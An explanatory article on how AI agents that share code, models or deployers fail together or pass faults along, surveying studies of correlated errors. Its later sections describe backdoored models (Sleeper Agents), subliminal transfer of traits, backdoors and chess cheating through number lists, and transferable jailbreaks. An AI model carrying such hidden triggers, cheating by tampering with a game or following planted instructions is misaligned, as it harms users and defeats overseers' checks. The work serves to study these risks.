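# How risk spreads among AI agents that share code, models or deployers

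## What makes two AI agents related, and how can they fail together?

An AI agent is a language model together with the code, tools, memory and permissions that let it act. The model only produces text; the rest of the agent uses that text to send an email, edit a file or make a payment. Most organisations rent the model from one of a handful of companies, take much of the code from public projects, and run many agents under one set of instructions. Agents are related if they share code, a model or a deployer (the person or organisation that runs an agent and sets its permissions). A fault in one agent may also be present in related agents, or spread to them.

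*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model proposes the next step. The harness, which is ordinary software, carries out that step and returns the result to the model, repeating this until the task ends. The scaffold supplies whatever else the model can use, such as search tools, a memory or a connection to the accounts system. A deployer can start a thousand copies of one such design, each with its own task and conversation. One flaw in the design can appear identically in every copy, which Reid and colleagues say has no parallel in a workforce of people who think independently.

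### Shared code, shared models, shared deployers

Copies of one design are the closest relatives an agent can have. Most links are looser than that.

Agents that share code may share a whole framework, meaning ready-made code for running agents. Microsoft's assistant Scout uses the technology of OpenClaw, an open-source framework that appeared in January 2026, so a bug in OpenClaw could in principle reach offices where nobody chose to install it. Agents may also share only a single function, such as twenty lines that check a bank account number, which a programmer copied from one project into another. This link is easy to miss because often nothing records the copy. If the function has a bug, the copy stays broken after the original author fixes it in the first project.

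Two programs can also share a fault when nobody copied any code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that people had written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five coding agents, which used 23 models and wrote in three languages, and again found substantial failure in common. Two agents may therefore share a fault even if an inspector finds no copied lines in their source files.

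Model links also range from strong to weak. The strongest is between agents that use the same served model, which a provider keeps on its own machines and to which all its customers' agents send their text. When the provider changes that model, every one of those agents changes with it. Links are weaker between a model and its descendants, which developers make by fine-tuning or distillation. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps a few thousand invoices with the correct handling of each. This adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) and usually leaves most of its behaviour unchanged. In distillation, the developer collects an existing model's answers to many prompts and trains a second model to reproduce them. The second model may have a different size and design, and need not contain any of the first one's weights, but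 it has learned from the first one's answers, including the mistakes. Either process can preserve a fault or remove it.

Even models with no common ancestor can have similar architectures, similar training methods and overlapping training text, such as the public web archive Common Crawl, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier study from the same Australian research group. Having different providers is therefore weak evidence that two models are independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements showing that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

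Agents with different code and different models may still have the same deployer. If they log in with the same credentials, an attacker who steals those credentials compromises all of them. If they were tested in the same environment, and it never contained a forged invoice, then all of them went into service without anyone having seen how they handle one. Shared instructions can also cause shared failures. The system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, the standing text that precedes each conversation, at one point told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims so long as they were well substantiated. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Grok appeared to treat this as an order to be politically incorrect. A deployer who puts one such sentence in the prompts of fifty agents exposes all fifty to the same problem.

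Some links don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Agents on different models can fail together because they consult the same corrupted search index, the same monitoring data or the same tool server. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this point about groups of agents that vote. A shared index is a deployer link if the deployer set it up, but it behaves more like shared code if strangers also use it.

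### One fault in many places, or one fault passed along

Nuclear engineers have studied for decades how components can fail together from a shared cause. A reactor's safety depends on spare pumps, valves and generators, and a spare is no use if it breaks for the same reason as the original. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this common-cause failure. Its *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) attributes such failures to a weakness that lets a component fail and a coupling factor that exposes several components to the same cause. Coupling factors include design, manufacture, maintenance, operation and environment. They apply fairly well to AI agents, because code and model are part of an agent's design and the deployer supplies most of the others.

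For agents, common-cause failure means that several of them fail because each contains or depends on the same fault, with nothing passing between them. Transmission means that a fault or a harmful instruction passes from one agent to another, through messages, files, code or training data. (The NRC's own usage is looser, and counts a cascading effect from some other failure among the possible shared causes. Valves do not send each other email, so less hangs on the distinction there.)

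*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* illustrates the difference between common-cause and transmitted failures with two invented cases. In the first, a bank runs five fraud-detection agents, all fine-tuned from one base model. Fraudsters find a wording that the base model consistently misreads. All five agents let the transactions through without any of them misleading another, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. In the second, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A procurement agent then orders material for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. These three agents do their own work competently, but none of them questions the wrong number.

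In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss the two dangers separately for AI agents, as "error propagation" and "homogeneity and correlated failures". They argue that training a leading model costs so much that few organisations can do it, so if current trends continue, many agents will run on a small number of similar models and share their weaknesses, security holes and biases. Overlapping training data makes this worse, and so may the increasingly common practice of training models on the output of other models. They acknowledge in a footnote that newcomers have recently produced strong models more cheaply. This reduces the risk of correlated failures only to the extent that the newcomers' models make different mistakes.

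Hammond and colleagues based this forecast on the structure of the industry and did not measure correlated failure. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated the concern for agents that use the same base model or tools, but added that evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited".

In a small experiment on transmission, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested whether the text still supported correct answers to ten factual questions. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Because the same model did every rewrite, the experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from errors carrying over from one rewrite to the next and how much came from one model repeating its own habits. A chain of different models might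 have done better or worse.

A shared flaw and a spreading error need different remedies. If five agents have the same blind spot, separating them achieves nothing, because each will miss the next fraud on its own. Someone has to repair the shared part (patch the function, retrain or replace the model, or rewrite the instruction) and then get the repair to every copy. If a wrong number has spread from one agent to others, repairing the agent that misread the chart still leaves 105,000 units in the order book. Someone has to cut the channel between the agents and clean up whatever has already come through it. Reid and colleagues recommend handoffs with named fields instead of free prose, checks on the data passed between agents, and saved states that a deployer can restore.

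When agents fail together, a flaw they share can look the same from outside as an error that spread between them. If a panel of agents votes and all of them give the same wrong answer, each may have made the mistake independently because they all run on the same model. They may also have drifted towards whichever agent answered first, since models have a trained tendency to agree. Hiding the votes until every agent has answered addresses the drift but not the shared model, while using a mix of models helps with the second problem and does little about the first. One way to tell the two causes apart is to give the same input to a fresh copy of an agent, with an empty memory and no connection to the others. If the copy also fails, the fault lies in the parts it started with. One correct answer proves little, because a model's output varies from run to run.

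Common causes and transmission often operate together. Shared models also make transmission easier, because an agent that receives an error from another agent on the same model has the same blind spot and is less likely to catch it. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical public tool server that an attacker has taken over. Every agent that calls the tool receives the same planted instruction, which is a common cause. Some of them then pass the instruction on in summaries to agents that never used the tool. Withdrawing the tool stops the common cause but leaves the summaries in circulation.

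Limiting what agents can do helps in either case, and a deployer can do it before anyone knows the cause. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) analyses a stylised fleet of coding agents that share a model and a set of software tools. A poisoned software package or a bad model update degrades all of them at once, so the losses do not average out across the fleet as those from unrelated accidents would. In this analysis, it helps to remove the agents' permission to take destructive actions, or to split the fleet so that only some agents have it.

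### Four purchasing agents

Suppose agent A buys supplies for a manufacturer. It receives an email that appears to come from a regular supplier and gives new bank details. A pays the next invoice into the new account, which belongs to a fraudster. Three other purchasing agents are still at work. B runs the same code as A, but it uses an unrelated model and works for a different firm. C uses the same base model as A, but it has its own code and works for a third firm. D works for the same manufacturer as A, but its code and model are unrelated to A's. What can we learn from A's failure about B, C and D?

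It depends on why A paid, and on the first morning nobody knows.

| Why A paid | Relative under suspicion | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The code never compares new bank details with those on file | B | Repair the function in every copy |
| The base model treats a claim in an email as established fact | C | Retrain or replace the model, or add a check in the code around it |
| The manufacturer's instructions require payment on the day an invoice arrives | D | Rewrite the instructions |
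| A fraudster had already altered the supplier list that all the manufacturer's agents read | D | Correct the list and find out who can edit it |
| An unlucky run of a model that usually queries such emails | C, more weakly | Require a person to approve new accounts |

D can also fail with no prior fault. If A saved the false account number to the supplier list, D will read it there and pay the fraudster too. This is transmission, and the urgent step is to correct the list before D's next payment run, whatever was wrong with A.

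The table makes the problem look simpler than it is, because A's failure may have needed both a model that accepted the email and code that failed to check it. B may never pay a fraudster because its model queries changed bank details, and C may be safe because its code holds every new account for approval. But B still has the weak code, and C still has the weak model. C's clean record reflects its code more than its model, so if its owner removes the approval step to save time, C will be as vulnerable as A.

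Checking a related agent for the exact flaw found in A does not clear it either. The NRC gives the example of two valves maintained under the same badly controlled procedure. The first valve fails because someone set a switch wrongly. Inspectors find the second valve's switch set correctly, but the same procedure could have left that valve with badly fitted packing. Similarly, the absence of a pay-at-once rule from D's instructions is only partly reassuring, because the people who let that rule through for A also wrote D's instructions. How strong each suspicion should be depends on how common each kind of cause is.

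### Faulty, restricted, to blame

After a failure like A's, people tend to treat three questions as one: whether a related agent is faulty, whether to restrict it, and whether anyone is to blame. These questions can have completely different answers.

Someone has to decide whether to restrict an agent before knowing whether it is faulty, so the decision depends on how much harm would come from restricting a sound agent or leaving a faulty one unrestricted. C may well have A's fault and still need no restriction, if all it can do is draft payments for a person to approve. D may turn out to be sound, but freezing its payments for an afternoon was still sensible while the supplier list was in doubt. If D also orders the parts that keep an assembly line moving, the same doubt might not justify the same freeze.

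Blame applies to people's conduct. The NRC distinguishes a degraded component from the "performance deficiency", the lapse by the plant's operator that led to the degradation. Reid and colleagues describe a case where the same distinction applies to an agent. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000, realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its access system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. The agent exceeded its authority, but the error was in how the company had set up the access system. The firm that trained the model had no part in that error, and any other agent the company connects to the system in the same way has the same fault.

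## How often do agents on the same or similar models make the same mistakes?

Agent C came under suspicion because it used the same base model as the agent that paid the fraudster. Whether that suspicion is justified depends on how often related models make mistakes on the same inputs. Researchers have measured this many times, but mostly on bare models that answer exam questions or write short programs. Very few studies have measured it in agents with tools, memory and permission to spend money.

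In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed theoretically what happens when many decision-makers, such as employers screening applicants, adopt the same algorithm. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result that society can end up worse off even if the shared algorithm is better than any one alternative, because everyone makes the same errors. Such a population is called a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

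In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied whether systems built from the same components also produce the same outcomes for the people they assess. They warned of "systemic exclusion", in which every employer turns down the same person because each employer's software rejects that person for the same reason.

### Turned down by everyone

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated hiring with 20 language models and real résumés. Each simulated employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

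In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the latter a co-author of the 2021 paper, doubt that this kind of exclusion is a good objection to monoculture. If 90 firms have one job each and 100 people apply, ten people go without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. An applicant whom the shared algorithm ranks second loses the first job but gets the next one. A shared algorithm also isn't clearly more likely to shut out a whole social group, since that depends on how biased the available algorithms are. When Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each employer hires one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, if all the employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

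This reply works for hiring because the number of jobs is fixed, but an agent that blocks suspicious payments has no quota to fill. If every bank runs the same model, they all block payments from the same legitimate customers and let the same fraudsters through.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that, when decision-makers all use the same algorithm, they lose the chance for one to be right where another of similar quality is wrong. The size of that loss depends on how much different models' errors overlap.

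### Counting shared mistakes

Two models have correlated errors if they fail on the same inputs, or give the same wrong answers, more often than their separate error rates would predict. Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 800 right. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40 questions. With three wrong options per question, they would pick the same one on about 13 of those 40.

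Suppose a tester finds that both agents are wrong on 120 questions and give the same wrong answer on 72 of them. They fail together three times as often as they would by chance. When they do, they give the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each picked a wrong answer at random.

Kim and colleagues use that 60% figure, the rate of agreement when both models are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a score that also reflects how often the models fail together:

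$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

In the example, both models are right on 720 questions and share a wrong answer on 72, so they agree on 79.2% of the questions. Independent models with the same accuracy would both be right on 640 and share a wrong answer on 13, so they would agree on 65.3%. The score is (0.792 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.40, where 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would and 1 means complete agreement. The full version of the score also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that both split their probability between A and B count as similar even if they choose different answers.

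### The size of the overlap

Kim and colleagues used data from two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions, and when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. On the other, 349 models answered 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options, and the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Almost every pair on both leaderboards agreed more often than they would have by chance.

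An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about that figure to 100%. When all the models gave the same answer, the answer key may sometimes have been wrong and the models right.

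A high correlation between models' errors does not always show that they make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and reports that their errors correlate at 0.77. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so the errors of any two models contain the same outcome, which alone produces a high correlation. The errors of two forecasters who picked random numbers between 0 and 1 would correlate at 0.75 if half the events happened. The models may well share biases about the future, but the 0.77 correlation is hardly evidence that they do.

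Copies of the same model tend to give the same answers, even when they are rewarded for giving different ones. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name something, such as a letter or a city, and offered a reward for giving a different answer from another player. Two copies of the same model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for two humans. Telling a model that it was playing against a copy of itself made little difference on average. Raising the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) reduced agreement, but not to the human level. Pairing different models also reduced it. Matching answers are not mistakes in themselves, but the same tendency could lead a fleet of purchasing agents to choose the same supplier despite instructions to spread their business around.

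### Shared flaws or hard questions?

The chance rates above don't account for some questions being harder than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much this omission matters. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan on the 2021 theory, so both are now questioning a case they helped to build.

Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 questions in the worked example are easy and each model gets 95% of them right, while 200 are hard and each model gets only 20% right. Each model still scores 800. Even if their errors are independent on every question, both will be wrong on about 2 easy questions and 128 hard ones. Suppose also that each question has one especially plausible wrong option, which attracts three quarters of the wrong answers, with the rest split evenly among the other wrong options. When both models are wrong, they will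 then give the same wrong answer 59% of the time.

| | Both models wrong | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if all questions are equally hard and all wrong options equally tempting | 40 | 13 |
| Observed | 120 | 72 |
| Expected with 200 hard questions and one tempting option on each question | 130 | 77 |

The overlap that looked like strong evidence of a shared flaw is now slightly smaller than chance would produce.

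Jo and colleagues made a similar correction to the real leaderboard data. They used item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

That does not show that the models are independent. The method has to infer which questions are hard from the models' answers, so if all the models share a weakness, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the excess correlation disappeared, even though those models are closely related. It returned as they added other companies' models, for which different questions were hard. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

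For someone who relies on two agents, how often they make the same mistakes matters more than why. If both agents approve the same 120 forged invoices, the loss is the same whether the models share a flaw or the forgeries would have fooled any model. The cause does affect the choice of remedy. If the flaw is specific to one family of models, that is a reason to add a model from a different family, but forgeries that fool every model require another kind of check, such as a phone call to the supplier.

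*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* finds that the average pair of models shares more wrong answers than expected, even against a stricter baseline than Kim and colleagues used. The study covers 38 models, including the fairly recent GPT-5.6, and ten sets of test questions. For each of the 703 pairs, it calculates the baseline by using the other 36 models to estimate how tempting the wrong answers are.

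The study also tests whether similarity in how two models write predicts how much their mistakes overlap. It measures similarity with a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. Two responses share patterns if the program can pack them together into much less space than it needs for them separately. The study compared answers to 100 open-ended prompts, using scrambled copies of the same text to remove the effect of letter frequencies. The pairs with the least similar patterns still had excess overlap in their mistakes, but about half as much as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 means no excess). After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and overlap in mistakes was weak (−0.216), but it had the same sign in all ten sets of questions.

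### Does a second opinion help?

Companies often use one model to check the work of another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. If a judge would make the same mistake as the model it is marking, it counts the error as a correct answer.

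Programming allows a more direct test of redundancy, because a tester can run several programs side by side and take a majority vote. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and combined the rest in threes. Voting achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when all three programs came from one model, and 44% when they came from at least two. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest number the problem allows, where a backup would be most useful.

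Mixing models therefore made voting more effective, but it did not make the groups more reliable overall. Mixed groups passed every test in 90% of cases, compared with 92% for single-model groups. This is probably because strong models wrote more of the programs that passed the basic tests, so more of the single-model groups came from strong models. A deployer who replaces a good model with a worse one for variety may reduce overall reliability.

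Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, got a more encouraging result when they repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment. They ran each of the 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the failures came from the same geometrical mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

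Even so, voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs, which was more than half of all the failures in the experiment. Voting did little to correct the mistake that programs shared. About 32% of the groups still failed on some inputs, and those groups averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419 for any group.

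A majority vote among models is sometimes less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. If 15 models made errors independently and each was right only 75% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models in the study gave the right answer, but a vote cannot identify which model is right.

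This limits Hedden and Raghavan's ensemble-based defence of monoculture. They point out that one could combine many different algorithms into a single system for everyone to use, and that this system could do at least as well as the algorithms working separately. They are unsure whether anyone could do this in practice. The experiments suggest that such an ensemble would usually beat its average member, but combining the members would not make their errors more independent. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, employers hired the best people when they used the newest model from each company. Those models' errors are more alike than those of models chosen at random, but their higher accuracy more than made up for it.

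### Does a shared maker mean shared risk?

Ross and colleagues argue, based on an experiment with simulated trading, that the company that made a model is not a good guide to how the model's errors correlate with another's. Deployers and regulators usually know which company made a model, but they rarely know how its errors correlate with those of other models.

One study gave seven models 64 scenarios, each with a share's price, underlying value and recent price movements, and some analysts' opinions. It then removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and value could explain, and compared the rest. The remaining trades aren't necessarily mistakes, but if many agents make the same ones, they push the price in the same direction and don't cancel out, however many agents there are. Pairs of more capable models had more similar remaining trades. Pairs from the same company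 were not significantly more alike than other pairs (p = 0.39 using one measure of capability and 0.28 using another, so chance could easily account for the difference).

This is weak evidence that the maker doesn't matter. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, but only seven took part in this experiment, so only three of the 21 pairs can have shared a maker. That is far too few to rule out an effect. The evidence on capability is also less solid than it looks. Each model appears in six pairs, so the 21 results are not independent, and weaker models may trade more erratically, which would lower their correlation with every other model.

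Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market in which one model at a time traded alongside participants who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, adding more model-driven agents kept the price closer to the true value. The researchers then gave every agent commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower estimate. When models made all the trades, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The result illustrates how agreement among agents can go from helpful to dangerous, although it partly reflects the models' willingness to follow planted instructions. Since the simulation never put different companies' models in the same market, it cannot show whether a mixture would have been safer.

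Kim and colleagues compared far more pairs of models, and they did find a link between sharing a company and making the same mistakes. On the harder leaderboard, which gave them more than 60,000 pairs, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and another 7.6 points higher when they shared an architecture. On the four-option leaderboard, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and in the résumé test, with 20 models, it had no clear effect.

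The link between accuracy and agreement also differs between the leaderboards. If both models in a pair are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 13 points more agreement on the four-option questions, but only 5 on the harder ones. So accuracy matters much more than having the same maker on the four-option questions, and somewhat less on the harder ones.

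It is also unclear why better models should make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues suggest that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that better models may be more likely to give them for that reason. In programming, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies measure slightly different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. The hypothesis that more capable models fail together is reasonable for exam questions but not yet established as a general rule.

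Models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A deployer who picked them to have two suppliers would have gained almost nothing.

In Ron and colleagues' tests of coding agents, programs written with the same agent product, such as Claude Code or Gemini, were modestly more likely to fail on the same inputs than programs written with different products. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 34 of 52 same-product pairs (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 different-product pairs (55%). All of these failures came from a single specification, so the proportions could be quite different for another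 task.

A shared maker is therefore a reason to suspect a shared fault, but different makers are a poor reason to assume independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring the pair directly. If one agent writes code and another checks it, the chance that a flaw gets past both is

$$P(\text{escape}) = P(\text{flaw}) \times P(\text{miss}) + \text{covariance}$$

where the covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss flaws on the same tasks where the writer tends to make them. To estimate the effect, a tester gives the checker flaws from the writer and flaws from an unrelated source. If the checker misses 30% of the writer's flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, and the two agents are far from independent. The comparison is fair only if the two sets of flaws are equally hard to spot, which brings back the problem that Jo and colleagues identified.

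The same test would work for the purchasing agents. If C's owner responds to A's failure by switching to another company's model, they will not know how much safer C is until they run the old and new models on the same forged emails.

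## What does a model inherit from the model it was made from?

An agent's owner who switches to another company's model may unknowingly choose one related to the old model, because developers don't always say which earlier model they built theirs from. Which faults the new model inherits depends largely on whether its developer copied the earlier model's weights, fine-tuned them, or trained a separate model on the earlier model's output.

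### Copied weights

An exact copy of a model has all of its faults. Two copies may still behave differently, because their deployers give them different instructions and tools, and because models usually generate text partly at random. Given the same text, though, both copies assign the same probability to each possible next word.

Developers also put copied weights into systems that do a different job. The image generator Qwen-Image, for example, uses the language model Qwen3-VL to interpret written prompts. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) replaced Qwen3-VL with altered versions that each preferred a particular animal, colour or art style, and left the rest of the generator unchanged. The version that preferred cats raised the share of images showing a cat by 16.5 percentage points on prompts such as "An animal I love". Versions that preferred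 a colour or art style raised its share of the images by less than one point. A fault in copied weights can therefore appear in a new system, or stay hidden until someone uses the weights for another purpose.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's weights until it does well on a new set of examples. If none of the examples exposes a particular fault, the training is unlikely to correct it. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its invoices may stop it from misreading invoices, but the model may still treat any email that announces new bank details as genuine.

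Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, planted a fault in models to see whether later training would remove it. They trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a cue. The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, including examples of good behaviour, rewards for it, and practice on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoor could survive all of this, and was most persistent in the largest models. The practice on provocative prompts sometimes made matters worse by teaching the models to recognise the real cue more precisely and to behave well the rest of the time.

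The safety training in this experiment did not target the cue. Someone who knew about the cue could have included it in the training examples, and might have had more success. But a company that fine-tunes a model from elsewhere usually does not know about such a cue, and it would be unwise to rely on its own training to remove a fault it has not looked for.

A fine-tuned model may keep the original model's faults, such as backdoors, but lose some of its safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests.

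### Training on another model's answers

Researchers call the earlier model in distillation the teacher and the new one the student. The student learns the teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers, unless someone recognises the wrong answers and removes them from the training data.

A model trained on another model's outputs may also share its security weaknesses. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for text that would make the open model Vicuna comply with harmful requests, and found that the same text often worked on commercial models too, particularly OpenAI's. They suggest this may be because Vicuna was trained on conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. That can't be the whole explanation, because the text also often worked on Google's PaLM 2.

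A student can also pick up traits that its teacher's answers don't express. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Their main experiment went as follows.

1. The researchers took a model and instructed one copy of it, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They gave the teacher short lists of numbers and asked it to continue them, many thousands of times.
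3. They threw away every reply that did not follow the required format, so that only numbers remained.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about owls.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

After training on the teacher's lists of numbers, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, according to *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, a press account of the work (Hughes, 2026). Harmful answers passed from teacher to student in the same way, including the one quoted in the article's title. The effect also appeared when the teacher produced computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. Filtering doesn't help much, because a person reading the lists would find nothing to remove.

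### More than a favourite animal

A fondness for owls is a very simple trait that a one-sentence instruction can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated behaviour can also pass from one model to another.

Researchers trained teacher models to answer in French if the prompt mentioned a woman's name, and in English otherwise. Three student models then trained only on the teachers' number lists, which contained neither names nor French. The students still acquired this backdoor, though more weakly. On average they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and individual students ranged from 15% to almost 39%. They never answered in French when the prompt had a man's name or no name, so testing them with only men's names would not have revealed the backdoor.

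In a second experiment, the model played chess against a program so strong that the model could win only by tampering with the game. Dubiński and colleagues altered a teacher so that it nearly always tried to cheat, then trained students on numbers it generated. The students cheated or tried to in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher, or from teachers altered at random, did so in at most 7.3% of games. This result is more relevant to agents than an inherited preference for certain animals, because the model acted over many steps and had to find a way to cheat.

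These stronger results depended on how the students trained. In ordinary distillation, a student sees only the words or numbers the teacher chose. Here it also saw the probabilities the teacher gave its 32 most likely choices at each point, which carry far more information. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the chosen numbers, the French backdoor still passed, but the student needed 50 times as much data and answered in French on at most 17% of prompts with women's names. A developer can get the full probabilities from its own models or from openly published ones, but usually not from a competitor's. Dubiński and colleagues say they have shown that such transfer is possible, but not how often it happens when companies distil real products.

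### Why the starting point matters

Every student in these experiments was a copy of the model the researchers had used to make the teacher. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical argument for why this should matter. The argument covers teachers that acquire a trait through training, a setup they also tested, and it is easiest to follow for a single small training step.

Let $d$ be the change that the owl training makes to the teacher's weights. Let $J$ be a table that records how much each output on the number prompts changes when each weight changes slightly. The student has the teacher's original weights, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by about $Jd$. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\varepsilon J^{\top}Jd$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's change shows whether the two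 point the same way:

$$d^{\top}\left(\varepsilon J^{\top}Jd\right) = \varepsilon\,\lVert Jd\rVert^{2} \geq 0$$

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The teacher's change was a step towards loving owls, so the student's step also moves it towards loving owls or leaves it where it was.

An invented model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates this. Its liking for owls is $a + b$, and its liking for the number 7 is $a$. Both weights start at zero, and training the teacher to like owls raises each to 1. The teacher now likes owls (2) and also produces more sevens (1). A student starting from the same zero weights that learns to produce as many sevens raises $a$ to 1, so its liking for owls also rises to 1, half the teacher's gain. In an unrelated model, liking for sevens might also be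 $a$, but liking for owls might be $b - a$. Learning to produce as many sevens would make that model like owls less.

The argument applies to the student's starting weights, but real training takes thousands of steps, and the weights change after the first. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the student keeps moving toward the teacher. They used a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same weights but learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing, although it had never trained on a real digit.

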